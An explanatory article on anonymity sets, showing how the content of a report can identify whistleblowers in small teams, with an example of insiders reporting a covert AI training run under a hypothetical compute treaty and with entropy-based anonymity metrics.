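# Small anonymity sets and the limits of anonymity for insiders in tiny teams

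## What is an anonymity set, and why can encryption not enlarge it?

An anonymity set is the group of people who, given what an observer knows, could have sent a particular message. Computer scientists use the idea to measure how well a communication system hides its users. Someone who could be any of a million users is better hidden than someone who could be any of ten. The idea applies equally to whistleblowers, employees who report wrongdoing by their own organisation, because managers looking for the source of a report can start with a list of the people who knew the information in it.

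Suppose an engineer's team of five is secretly running a training job that breaks an international agreement limiting the training of very powerful AI models. Her country has joined the agreement, and she reports the job to the inspectorate, the international body that checks compliance. Her encryption is flawless, the network carries no trace of her address, and she does not sign the message. But the message gives the start date of the run and the building where the chips are, and only the five people on the team know both. Anyone who reads the message and knows the team can narrow the source to those five people, and better software would not increase that number.

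### Where the term comes from

The term "anonymity set" goes back to Chaum (1988), *The Dining Cryptographers Problem*. Three cryptographers learn that someone has paid for their dinner anonymously. It was either one of them or the US National Security Agency, and they want to find out which without exposing a colleague. Each flips a coin that only he and the neighbour on his right can see, so everyone sees two coins. Each then says aloud whether his two coins match or differ, except that a cryptographer who paid says the opposite. Because each coin is seen by two people, truthful answers always produce an even number of "different". One reversed answer makes the number odd, so they all know that one of the three paid. The other two still cannot tell who, because the coin each of them cannot see is equally likely to be heads or tails.

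A diner can send a message of any length by repeating the procedure. In the general version, any number of people take part, and pairs of them share secret random bits instead of coins. An observer may know some of these secrets. For that observer, two participants belong to the same anonymity set if a chain of secrets he does not know connects them. Chaum proved that the observer then learns nothing that helps him tell their messages apart. The protocol cannot help a person who is alone in the set, because "untraceability exists only among a set of possible actors", as Chaum put it.

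The proof covers only the coins and the answers, so the content of a message can still identify its sender. Suppose one diner uses the procedure to announce a mistake on page nine of the wine list, and only one of the three has opened the wine list. Everybody at the table knows who sent the message, even though the coins revealed nothing.

*A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) turned this into a general vocabulary. It defines anonymity from the point of view of an attacker, meaning anyone trying to identify the sender, whether or not they are in the right. A sender is anonymous if the attacker "cannot sufficiently identify the subject within a set of subjects". One message can therefore have several anonymity sets at once. A newspaper reader who hears that "an AI engineer" has reported something has many thousands of candidates, while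 the project's head of security, who holds the access list, has five.

Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that an attacker forgets nothing, so the anonymity set does not grow when people join later. If the project hires twenty engineers the month after the report, there are still five suspects. Encryption cannot enlarge the set either, because, as they note from the information theorist Claude Shannon, no security mechanism can remove knowledge the attacker already has. Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it, which keeps an eavesdropper from learning more. It cannot make a manager forget who was on the team, and it also doesn't hide the text from the recipient, who has to read the report to act on it.

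For most of their document, Pfitzmann and Hansen explicitly assume that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message. This is a sensible way to divide the work for network designers, but it excludes the main danger for an insider who holds a rare piece of knowledge, which is that the content itself can identify them.

### Confidentiality, channel anonymity and content

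People use the word "anonymous" for several protections that have little to do with one another.

Confidentiality means that the recipient knows who the source is and keeps the name within a small circle. Article 16 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive requires this for internal and external reports. Authorised staff may not disclose a reporter's identity, or any information from which someone could deduce it, to anyone else without the reporter's consent, except where the law requires disclosure for an investigation or a court case. The name still exists in a file or in an official's memory, and somebody may get it out. *One piece of the puzzle* (Schiffner and Berendt, 2022) lists "mistaking confidentiality for anonymity" as a threat to whistleblowers because pressure on the trusted recipient can reveal the source.

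Channel anonymity protects the sender of a message from being identified by how the message travelled. Even the recipient need not know the sender's name. Berendt and Schiffner (2022), in *Whistleblower protection in the digital age*, describe the best-known tool, Tor, which passes a message through three relays that the sender selects. It works as long as the three relays do not all collude. Several whistleblowing systems run on Tor.

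Anonymity against the content is harder to achieve. A source has it only if even a reader who knows the organisation well would think many people could have written the report. Content identification happens when such a reader works out the author from what the report says or how it is written.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* offers AI insiders both confidentiality and channel anonymity. People who work with AI developers can use it to report breaches of the EU's AI law without giving a name, and can then answer follow-up questions in a secure inbox. According to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary by AIWI, a group that helps AI insiders find legal advice, three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the source's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. AIWI had some input into the channel's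 policies, and says that it cannot verify the protections in practice. These are serious safeguards for the source's name and the route the report takes, but they don't prevent the content of a report from identifying its source. The inbox may even add to that risk, since it links a source's answers together and each answer can contain one more fact that few people knew.

Berendt and Schiffner call the content problem "epistemic non-anonymisability", because knowledge of the reported facts points to a small group. They go through the ways an organisation might identify a whistleblower and ask which of them a reporting system can prevent. They consider names, employee numbers and network addresses solvable design problems. Access logs, cameras and document watermarks are worse, because the organisation itself runs them and often needs them for ordinary security. The content of the message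 is perhaps the largest problem. If managers discussed something illegal at a meeting, everyone there, often including the person the report accuses, knows who else attended. A report of what they said came from somebody in the room, however it was sent. In their slides, Berendt and Schiffner ask, "Who are the knowers?" A knower is a person who had access to a given fact before anyone reported it.

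When Edward Snowden leaked documents from the NSA in 2013, the source could have been any of tens of thousands of technical staff. Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Snitches Get Stitches*, think his case is unusual. They read the cases that a British whistleblowing charity had published and found that in most of them only a small group, sometimes one person, had known the facts.

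Berendt and Schiffner think something can be done about the problem, because the number of people who know a secret depends partly on how managers run the organization. Small meetings, restricted files and detailed logs make anonymity sets smaller, and a company could change these practices. This is good advice for an accounting department that wants to hear about fraud. But managers of a covert project, meaning a training run or computing cluster hidden from the inspectorate, seem unlikely to follow it. They keep the group small on purpose to protect the secret, and if someone reports the project, they can use the list of people with access as a list of suspects.

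### Why the smaller set governs

The channel and the content each leave a set of possible authors. Write C for the people who could have used the channel and K for the knowers of what the report contains. The author is in both, so an observer who has both clues need only look at the overlap, C ∩ K. An overlap can never be larger than the smaller of the two groups:

|C ∩ K| ≤ min(|C|, |K|)

Suppose a firm has 2,000 employees, and a reporting tool lets a sender prove that she works there without revealing which employee she is. The proof may well help the inspectorate believe her, and it gives her a channel set of 2,000. But if her report contains facts that only five employees knew, the overlap is five, and the other 1,995 employees give her no cover. The overlap would still be five if the channel mixed her message with those of a million strangers.

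The overlap can be smaller than either set, so the choice of channel still matters. *Snitches Get Stitches* points out that if six people have access to a document and only one of them ever uses Signal, the encrypted messaging app, then leaking it through Signal is unwise. *Seeking Anonymity in an Internet Panopticon* (2013) describes how the FBI caught a Harvard student who had sent a bomb threat through Tor. Tor and the Harvard network both had many users at the time, but few people were on both at the relevant moment. The choice of channel can therefore reduce five suspects to one, but it cannot raise the number above five.

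The same arithmetic applies within a single report. *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services* (2026) states the general rule for an attacker who watches a network repeatedly. Each observation t gives a set A_t that contains the true target, and the attacker keeps only those who appear every time:

I_t = A_1 ∩ A_2 ∩ … ∩ A_t

As observations accumulate, I_t can stay the same or shrink. The facts in a report have the same effect. Suppose that twenty people know a hidden cluster exists, nine of them know when it started up, and eight of them know which team's code it runs. Perhaps only two people know all three facts. A report that mentions all three then came from one of those two, even though a source who considered each fact separately might feel fairly safe.

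An employer's list of people who knew the information may be wrong, however, because people overhear things and leave documents on printers. The real author may then be missing from the list, which is some comfort to the author but not to the people on it. Suspicion also usually falls on some of those people more than others, so anonymity depends on how likely each person seems to be the author as well as on how many people are listed.

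### The inspected party and what it can see

The agreement in the engineer's story is hypothetical, though researchers have drafted versions of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty body with secure, confidential and "optionally anonymous" reporting channels. It also provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site based on credible information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise includes whistleblower programmes, with channels meant to withstand intense state surveillance. An insider with something to report would therefore have an inspectorate willing to listen, but the inspected state or developer has access logs and staff lists. It can dismiss the suspects or, if it is a state, punish them more severely.

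An opponent like this can attack the channel too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the inspected party might block or alter an insider's messages, and that tools such as Tor do not protect people who work under video surveillance or on compromised computers. The paper prefers in-person visits to a building that the inspectorate secures. All employees could make visits of equal length so that no one is singled out, which would make the channel set as large as the workforce, although the paper concedes that this may be impractical for firms with around 100,000 staff. The overlap rule still applies, however, so if only five people knew what the inspectors later act on, everyone else's visits do not hide the source.

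The inspected party also does not have to narrow five suspects to one. *Riposte* (2015), which presents a messaging system built to hide a sender among millions, points out that an employer facing a set of ten can retaliate against all ten, which it calls the "punish-them-all" attack. The attack works without breaking the encryption or investigating who sent the message. It would be impractical against a million people, but with five it might only leave the project without its engineers. That is a real deterrent if they are hard to replace, but the source does not control it.

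How far the inspected party can narrow down who wrote the report depends on what it learns. In the worst case it obtains the report itself, either through a leak at the inspectorate or because a court or dispute procedure requires the inspectorate to produce its evidence. Every fact in the text is then a clue to who wrote it, and so is the style. A leaked summary contains fewer facts and usually fits more people, but if only five people knew the central fact, a single sentence revealing it narrows the possible writers to those five.

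Often the inspected party will see only that inspectors have arrived. Richter and Kusner (2026) analyse this situation in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, with AI developers as a leading example. Their adversary is the audited organisation, which knows nearly everything about its own affairs and sees whom the auditor chooses to audit, but never sees a report. They assume an adversary this strong because a guarantee that holds against it also holds against weaker ones, and the assumption is nearly true of the managers of a five-person project. Richter and Kusner argue that if only a few employees had access to the relevant information, the audit alone can reveal who probably reported. They add that whistleblower laws typically require the reporting channel to be confidential but guarantee nothing about what an organisation may infer from the auditor's later actions.

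An inspection is still weaker evidence of an insider than a document is. Satellite images, a supplier's tip or a routine schedule might have prompted it, and in that case there may be no insider to find. How plausible those explanations are depends on how the inspectorate usually chooses sites.

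## How many people would know about a hidden training run or cluster?

The engineer in the earlier example shared her secret with four colleagues. A real covert project might need more people, because training a large AI model takes many kinds of work. Nobody has published the staff list of a hidden training run, so the evidence is indirect. AI developers often name the people who worked on a model, and researchers who study verification have listed the jobs that a violation would involve.

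### Team sizes that developers have published

For *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in three developers' technical reports. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, including 85 core contributors. Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, including 222 core contributors, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini, including 712. These models date from 2023 and 2024. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty described earlier, includes counts for several other models, three of them from 2025. Its counts for Chinese developers are much lower.

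| Model | Year | Core contributors | All credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 85 | 287 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 2023 | 712 | 1,254 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google DeepMind) | 2024 | – | 1,135 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | – | 199 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | – | 470 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | – | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | – | 168 |

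These counts are only a rough guide. Each developer decides whom to credit and who belongs to the core. The draft treaty's count for Llama 3 is 559, thirty more than Baker and colleagues found, perhaps because Baker and colleagues left out external collaborators. The GPT-4 figure excludes Microsoft, whose staff managed the infrastructure. Baker and colleagues also warn that the lists probably omit product staff, suppliers' employees, and people who build and maintain data centres. But a list can also include many people who would never learn the one fact that makes a project illegal. A contributor count could therefore be higher or lower than the number of people who know.

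A much smaller team can also train a large model. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Only 13 billion of them are active for any one token, which is a word or part of a word. The report has 23 named authors from two companies, Arcee AI and Prime Intellect, plus a team from a third, DatologyAI. They trained the model on 17 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which gives

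6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. About two dozen named people and a data team openly trained a model using more than that. The author list probably omits some of the people who built and ran the data centre, but it suggests that the number of people who know what a forbidden run consists of could be far smaller than 287.

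Some breaches would need even fewer people. The draft treaty restricts certain AI research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the computing power of fewer than eight H100s (Nvidia AI chips) for each. A few researchers could do that kind of work in an ordinary office.

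A covert project also has to recruit from a small pool. The draft treaty's notes put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and quote David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. If a few of those people stopped publishing and changed jobs at the same time, an intelligence agency might notice without an insider's report.

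### Who would know about each kind of breach

Baker and colleagues divide violations into three types and list the employees who would have information about each.

A false declaration is a lie about work that the inspectorate knows is taking place. A developer might misstate where a model came from or what its safety tests found. Researchers and engineers on the declared project could notice that the description is wrong. The officials and managers who ordered the lie would know about it, as would any "spoofers", the specialists who trick the verification equipment. Builders and suppliers would probably not know, because the site and its chips are where the inspectorate expects them to be.

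If the undeclared work runs on a known cluster, the list also includes the staff who manage the cluster and can see which jobs are using its chips. Engineers on a legitimate project might also know something if managers altered their project to hide the forbidden one.

An undeclared cluster involves many more people. People have to design it, construct and guard the building, install the machines and keep everything running. Suppliers provide chips, other equipment and power, and finance, procurement and legal staff handle the paperwork.

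Most of these extra people know that a site exists but not what runs there. An electrician can see that a building draws a lot of power and has heavy cooling, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, AI chips don't look especially distinctive, and a site with 5,000 H100s would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity when the paper was written. Even someone who worked throughout a hidden site could therefore think it was an ordinary data centre.

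Maintenance staff are in a similar position. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3.1 model, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. At the same rate, a site with 5,000 chips would have two or three failures a day that somebody would have to deal with. This seriously limits where a state can hide a cluster. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) identifies hands-on maintenance as the main obstacle to putting one under the sea. But a technician only has to know which server failed, and can replace it without learning what it was computing.

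Whether such partial knowledge is useful to an inspectorate depends on how the agreement is being broken. The draft treaty would require states to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s. An undeclared cluster of that size is itself a breach, so an address from an electrician may be enough to justify an inspection. Hundreds of people might have been able to supply that address, which gives the electrician a fairly large anonymity set. If the forbidden run takes place at a declared site, the inspectorate already has the address and needs to know what the chips are doing, which far fewer people can tell it.

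The electrician may also not realise she has anything to report, because she doesn't know what her government has declared. Baker and colleagues suggest that interviewers could show employees the relevant declarations and ask whether they match what the employees have seen.

Unfortunately, the inspectorate needs insiders most when the cluster is small, and small clusters have the fewest insiders. According to the draft treaty's notes, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy, those with 1,000 are uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 are likely to be quite difficult. However, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of detection methods, concludes that inspectors could not completely rule out even a hidden facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one would be hard. A cluster just above the treaty's limit of 16 chips would have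 cost around $500,000 in mid-2025 and might not need a construction crew. Training a given model also takes fewer chips over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate that training algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, so a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

A violator could instead spread the chips over many small sites and link them through the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that this takes far more people than training a model inside one secure facility, which a small team could in principle do. Workers would have to install and maintain equipment at hundreds or thousands of locations, and any of them might report it. The larger workforce makes a report more likely, but each reporter has less cover than the size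 of the workforce suggests. An installer who has seen only one site can report only that site, so the suspects would be the crew who worked there.

The people with the most specialised knowledge might have the least anonymity. One academic told Baker and colleagues that there are perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers in the United States. Only a handful of groups are very good at attacking hardware, and they all know each other. A report detailing how a project had tampered with its chips would point towards this small community before anyone checked an access list.

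### Keeping the decisive fact to a few people

Compartmentation means dividing a project so that each person learns only what their task requires. Intelligence agencies do this routinely, and the managers of a covert training run could do it too. They might tell the data team that its text is for a small, permitted model. The cluster's operators might see only a code name and a number of chips. A limit on computation applies to the total for the whole run, so managers could also split the records so that few people see the total. Perhaps only the project's director, the official who approved it and a few senior engineers would know both that the run exceeds the limit and that the inspectorate is unaware of it.

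Baker and colleagues consider a violator who involves only a small group of "well-vetted and surveilled individuals", and they are unsure whether rewards and legal protection would be enough to make anyone in such a group talk. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against non-state evaders but gives them a low rating against states, mainly because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders in another.

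However, compartmentation makes the work harder, because engineers who cannot see the whole system struggle to repair it. When the first attempts to train Trinity Large became unstable, Sirovatka and colleagues studied how the model divided work among its internal parts and replaced the method they had been using. This would be difficult without knowing the model's design and watching its training closely. An engineer who knows the number of active parameters and can see how many tokens the model has processed can do the multiplication above herself to find out whether the run is over the limit.

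Compartmentation therefore seems likely to work well against builders, suppliers and data workers, but less well against the engineers who keep the training run going. The need for those engineers probably sets a minimum size for the group that knows the decisive fact. Nobody has measured that minimum, but a handful of people seems plausible for a run like Trinity Large.

### Does AI make the team smaller?

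AI systems that write code and run experiments could reduce that minimum. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. He adds that humans were still important to that research in mid-2026.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek uses this kind of automation. AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, create the exercises that teach new models to program. One agent checks whether a software project can run and whether the results can be tested automatically, then designs a task. A second agent sets up the files and tests. Several more attempt the task while another looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes any problems. Constructing such tasks used to take a lot of manual effort. But the company says that the model's ability to create its own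 training tasks "remains far from perfect". Part of the raw material still comes from employees and outside partners who use the model in their daily work.

DeepSeek's credited team grew during this period. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists the company's researchers and engineers alphabetically by first name, with 50 names from the start of the list to "Hui Zeng". The same stretch of the list in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, released three months later, has 83. The company may have hired more people or credited more of those it had. Either way, a commercial developer has good reasons to use automation to do more work with the same staff, while a covert project has a reason to use it to do the same work with fewer people.

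*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates how much labour AI might eventually replace. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. By the same arithmetic, a covert project with a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity would have the equivalent of 20,000. The calculation assumes that AI systems match human experts and cost about as much to run as today's models, so it isn't evidence that current models can replace a research team.

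Some humans would still be involved even if engineering were fully automated. Baker and colleagues mention leaders, people who oversee the AI systems, and staff who build or maintain data centres. Automation would mostly remove engineers, the people most likely to know what the chips are used for. The builders and technicians would stay, but many of them know only that the site exists. The number of people who know what the chips are used for could therefore fall much faster than the total workforce, perhaps to a director and one or two supervisors.

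AI systems might make up for some of this loss. Baker and colleagues raise the idea of requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove this behaviour, but whoever removed it would be another person who knew about the project. Scher notes that an inspectorate could also monitor AI systems more intrusively than people, with fewer legal and ethical objections. But AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers.

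### How the number of knowers affects the chance of a report

Suppose that each knower reports with probability p, and that each decides independently of the others. The chance that all n knowers stay silent is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting, a figure used purely for illustration, the chance of at least one report is about 11 percent when six people know. With 23 people, the number of named authors on the Trinity Large report, it is about 37 percent. With 287, the number of people OpenAI credited for GPT-4, it is 99.7 percent. A report becomes more likely than not once 35 people know.

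A small team is therefore bad for both the inspectorate, which will probably hear nothing, and the insider, who has few colleagues to hide among. For a team of six to match the 99.7 percent, each member would need a 62 percent chance of reporting. If the inspectorate waited for two matching reports, its chances would be even lower.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. Managers of a covert project would presumably choose everyone by the same criteria, so if the vetting works, the whole team may be loyal. The law could have a similar effect. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the effort going into it to 1–10 percent of its previous level, although he calls the figure speculative. The people who carried on would be those most willing to break the law, and probably the least likely to report the work.

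To show how much this matters, the second and third rows of the table below keep the average probability at 2 percent but let loyalty vary from team to team. In the second row, half of all teams never report, and members of the other half each report with probability 4 percent. In the third row, nine teams in ten never report, and members of the remaining tenth each report with probability 20 percent.

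| Assumption | 6 knowers | 23 knowers | 287 knowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides independently | 11% | 37% | 99.7% |
| Half of teams are completely loyal | 11% | 30% | 50% |
| Nine in ten teams are completely loyal | 7% | 10% | 10% |

Shared loyalty greatly reduces the large team's chance of producing a report, but only modestly reduces the small team's, which was already low. In the third row, 287 knowers are barely more likely to produce a report than six, because adding people to a completely loyal team doesn't raise the chance, and a disaffected team would almost certainly produce a report with far fewer than 287 members. The 99.7 percent is therefore an upper limit for a group of 287 with an average probability of 2 percent, and the true figure could be much lower.

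Shared influences can also make everyone more willing to report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that at least 87 percent had reported for apparently moral reasons. If AI engineers would also report mainly for moral reasons, a frightening test result could make several team members willing to report at the same time, including people who passed vetting when the project seemed harmless.

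The probability p may depend on n. An engineer who knows that managers will suspect only six people has more to fear than one hidden among 287, and she may worry about what will happen to the other five. If this halves p for everyone on the team of six, the chance of at least one report falls from 11 percent to 6 percent. But people in a large group may each leave reporting to somebody else. If p falls in inverse proportion to the size of the group, from 2 percent with six knowers to about 0.04 percent with 287, the chance of at least one report stays at about 11 percent however many people know.

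It is hard to tell which of these effects is stronger. Only 13 percent of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases reported anonymously, which suggests that some determined people will speak even when they expect their employer to find out. Four of the 30 received death threats, so the risk was real. But the sample includes only people who reported, so it can't be used to estimate how many kept quiet because too few others would have come under suspicion.

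## How can the inspected party work back from a report to its author?

A report's author knew everything in it, so an investigator can list who knew each fact and keep only the people who appear on every list. If several people remain, other clues may make some of them more likely than others. Quantifying both steps shows how much each fact reduces the author's anonymity and where the reasoning can go wrong.

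### From facts to knowers

In this invented example, sixty people know that a developer is running a covert project. The inspectorate receives a report about it, and the developer's managers later obtain the text. The report names the building that houses the chips, which only 22 of the sixty know. It gives the date when training started, which only nine of the 22 know. It also reveals that the developer falsified its declaration to the inspectorate. Only three of the nine, Ana, Ben and Clara, know this.

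| Facts in the report | People who know all of them | Entropy | Probability for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project exists | 60 | 5.9 bits | 1.7% |
| The above, and the building | 22 | 4.5 bits | 4.5% |
| The above, and the start date | 9 | 3.2 bits | 11% |
| The above, and the false declaration | 3 | 1.6 bits | 33% |

The probabilities assume that the managers have no reason yet to suspect one knower more than another. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, equals log₂ n bits when n people are equally likely to be the author. With two suspects, the entropy is one bit. With sixty, it is about six bits, so an investigator would need about six yes-or-no questions to find the author if each question could halve the remaining suspects.

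Entropy falls by one bit whenever the number of suspects halves, whether from sixty to thirty or from four to two. Knowing the building rules out 38 people but lowers entropy by only about 1.4 bits. The false declaration rules out six people but lowers entropy by nearly 1.6 bits, because it cuts the group to a third. By this measure, the false declaration is the most revealing fact in the report, although it rules out the fewest people.

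The facts could come in any order and the same three people would remain. However, how much each fact narrows the list of possible authors depends on what else is in the report. If only Ana, Ben and Clara know about the false declaration, mentioning it already limits the list to them, and adding the building and the start date doesn't shorten it further. An insider usually can't work this out because she may not know who else knows what she knows, especially on a project that managers have divided into compartments. The managers probably have much better lists than hers because they drew up the compartments.

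A report can contain facts about its author as well as about the wrongdoing. Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024), in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle*, invent an employee called Jane Doe who sees her manager pour a toxin into a sink at work. In one version of her report, he does it "after our group meeting". "Our" places the author in his group of about five employees. If only Jane stayed behind when the meeting ended, "after" identifies her. Another version contains nothing about the author and gives only the manager's name, the date, the chemical and the room, but anyone with the company's organisation chart can look up who works for him and find the same group.

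Staufer and colleagues assume that only recorded information counts, though they mention in a footnote that the manager might simply know that Jane was the only witness, in which case even the second version identifies her. This assumption makes sense for a study of software that edits text, but it leaves out much of the risk to someone in a small team. Access logs might show that nine people opened a file, while the project's director remembers explaining it to only two of them.

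Software can speed up the search through records. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI's security team feeds news articles about the company's internal affairs into a customised ChatGPT with access to internal documents, Slack messages and emails. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the system finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The Information's story relied on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

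The inspectorate can also influence these lists. If employees could see the declarations about their own work, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes, all nine people who know the building and the start date might notice that the declaration is false. A report that mentioned the falsification would then leave nine suspects instead of three.

### Weighing the people who remain

Managers rarely suspect everyone on a list equally. Suppose that Ana objected to the project at an internal meeting and nobody else did. The managers think this makes her four times as likely to be the source as any one of her colleagues. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines that opinion with the contents of the report R:

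P(i | R) = P(i) × P(R | i) / Σⱼ [P(j) × P(R | j)]

Here P(i) is the prior probability, how likely person i seemed to be the source before the managers considered the text. P(R | i) is the likelihood, the chance that person i would have written this report if they were the source. P(i | R) is the posterior probability, how likely person i is to be the source once the managers have counted all the clues. The denominator adds up the product of prior and likelihood for everyone on the list, so that the posterior probabilities sum to one.

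Before they consider the text, Ana has four shares of suspicion and each of the other 59 people has one, so her prior is 4/63, or about 6 percent. The text then clears 57 people. Someone who didn't know a fact could not have included it, so their likelihood is zero. Taking the overlap of the knower sets is therefore a special case of Bayes' rule. Ana, Ben and Clara could all have written the report equally well, which means that their likelihoods are equal and cancel out:

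P(Ana | R) = 4 / (4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 67%

Ben and Clara each have about a 17 percent chance of being the author. The managers gave Ana's objection the same weight throughout. It gave her a 6 percent chance of being the author among sixty people, and would have given her 16 percent among 22 and 33 percent among nine. A clue that hardly matters in a large group can make someone the main suspect in a small one, because fewer people share the suspicion.

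The 67 percent depends heavily on the factor of four, which is the managers' guess. If they thought Ana only twice as likely as each of the others, her posterior would be 50 percent. A factor of ten would make it 83 percent. The managers do have some reason to suspect people who object. Berendt and Schiffner quote a 1981 description by Alan Westin of whistleblowers usually complaining inside the organisation before they go outside it. But even if most sources objected first, an objection is weak evidence in a company where many people complain and hardly anyone reports.

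People who object internally may come under suspicion anyway. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues recall that, before Edward Snowden went to the press, internal complaints about unlawful surveillance at the NSA led the FBI to act against people who had made them, such as Bill Binney.

Other clues change the weights in the same way. Berendt and Schiffner mention the exact time of a report, which could rule out employees whom colleagues could see at work at that moment. Reality Winner, who leaked an NSA document, was one of six people with access to it, and according to Schiffner and Berendt, only she had contacted the news outlet from her work computer. Writing style can also be a clue.

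### How much anonymity is left?

The managers' list still has three names, but that count no longer measures Ana's anonymity very well. In 2002, two groups of researchers independently proposed measuring anonymity by the probability the attacker assigns to each suspect instead of by the number of suspects.

In *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, Serjantov and Danezis use a pool mix to show that the size of an anonymity set can mislead. A pool mix is a server that collects messages and forwards them in random order, but holds a few back at random each time. Any message that comes out might have arrived at any time since the server started, so the anonymity set includes everyone who has ever used the server and grows without limit. Yet people who wrote long ago are very unlikely to be the sender. Similarly, adding a hundred people who almost certainly knew nothing to a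 list of suspects gives the report's author little extra cover.

They proposed using entropy, which has a general form for unequal probabilities:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For Ana, Ben and Clara this gives

H = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − 2 × (1/6) log₂(1/6) ≈ 1.25 bits

which is a third of a bit less than when the managers suspected all three equally. Serjantov and Danezis interpret the entropy as the amount of information the attacker still needs to be certain who sent the message, and they call it the "effective size" of the probability distribution. A number of people is easier to picture than a number of bits. Raising two to the power of the entropy gives the effective set size, which is the number of equally likely suspects that would leave the same uncertainty. Here it is 2^1.25, or about 2.4 people.

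Serjantov and Danezis also show that learning about one person can expose another. In one of their examples, any of five people could have written to a certain recipient. If the attacker learns that one of the first four wrote to somebody else, he can deduce that the fifth sent the message. Similarly, if Ben proves that he wasn't the source, Ana's posterior rises from 67 to 80 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about her.

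Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002), in *Towards measuring anonymity*, divide the entropy by the highest value it could take for the same number of people, N:

d = H / log₂ N

The result is 1 if the attacker suspects everyone equally and 0 if he is certain who the sender is. The researchers suggest a rough minimum of 0.8, but say the right minimum depends on what the system is for and shouldn't be set without thorough testing. Ana, Ben and Clara score 0.79, just short of 0.8, even though the managers think Ana is probably the source.

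Before the managers took her objection into account, the three would have scored a perfect 1. Any group whose members are equally suspect gets that score, even a group of two, as Díaz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They wanted to measure how much a communication system reveals, regardless of how many people use it. The score suits that purpose because an attacker who suspects everyone equally has learned nothing from the system. But for an insider, most of the danger comes from the group being so small. Dividing instead by the entropy of the original sixty suspects lowers the score to about 0.21, which better reflects how much the managers have learned.

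Both measures have another weakness, because entropy is an average over all the suspects. In *Measuring Anonymity Revisited*, Tóth, Hornák and Vajda compare two groups. In the first, the attacker gives each of 20 people a probability of 5 percent. In the second, he gives one person 50 percent and each of 100 others 0.5 percent. The entropy is 4.32 bits in both cases, so both groups have an effective set size of 20. But an attacker who always names the most likely person will be right 5 percent of the time with the first group and 50 percent of the time with the second. The uncertainty about the 100 unlikely suspects raises the average, which hides how exposed the main suspect is. Spreading the remaining 50 percent over more people can raise the entropy without limit while the main suspect stays at 50 percent.

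Tóth and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the highest probability that the attacker can assign to any one user, which they write as Θ. They prove that the entropy is at least −log₂ Θ, so a system that keeps every user's probability at or below Θ is at least as strong on average as one with 1/Θ equally likely users. The reverse isn't true, because entropy can be high even when one user is badly exposed.

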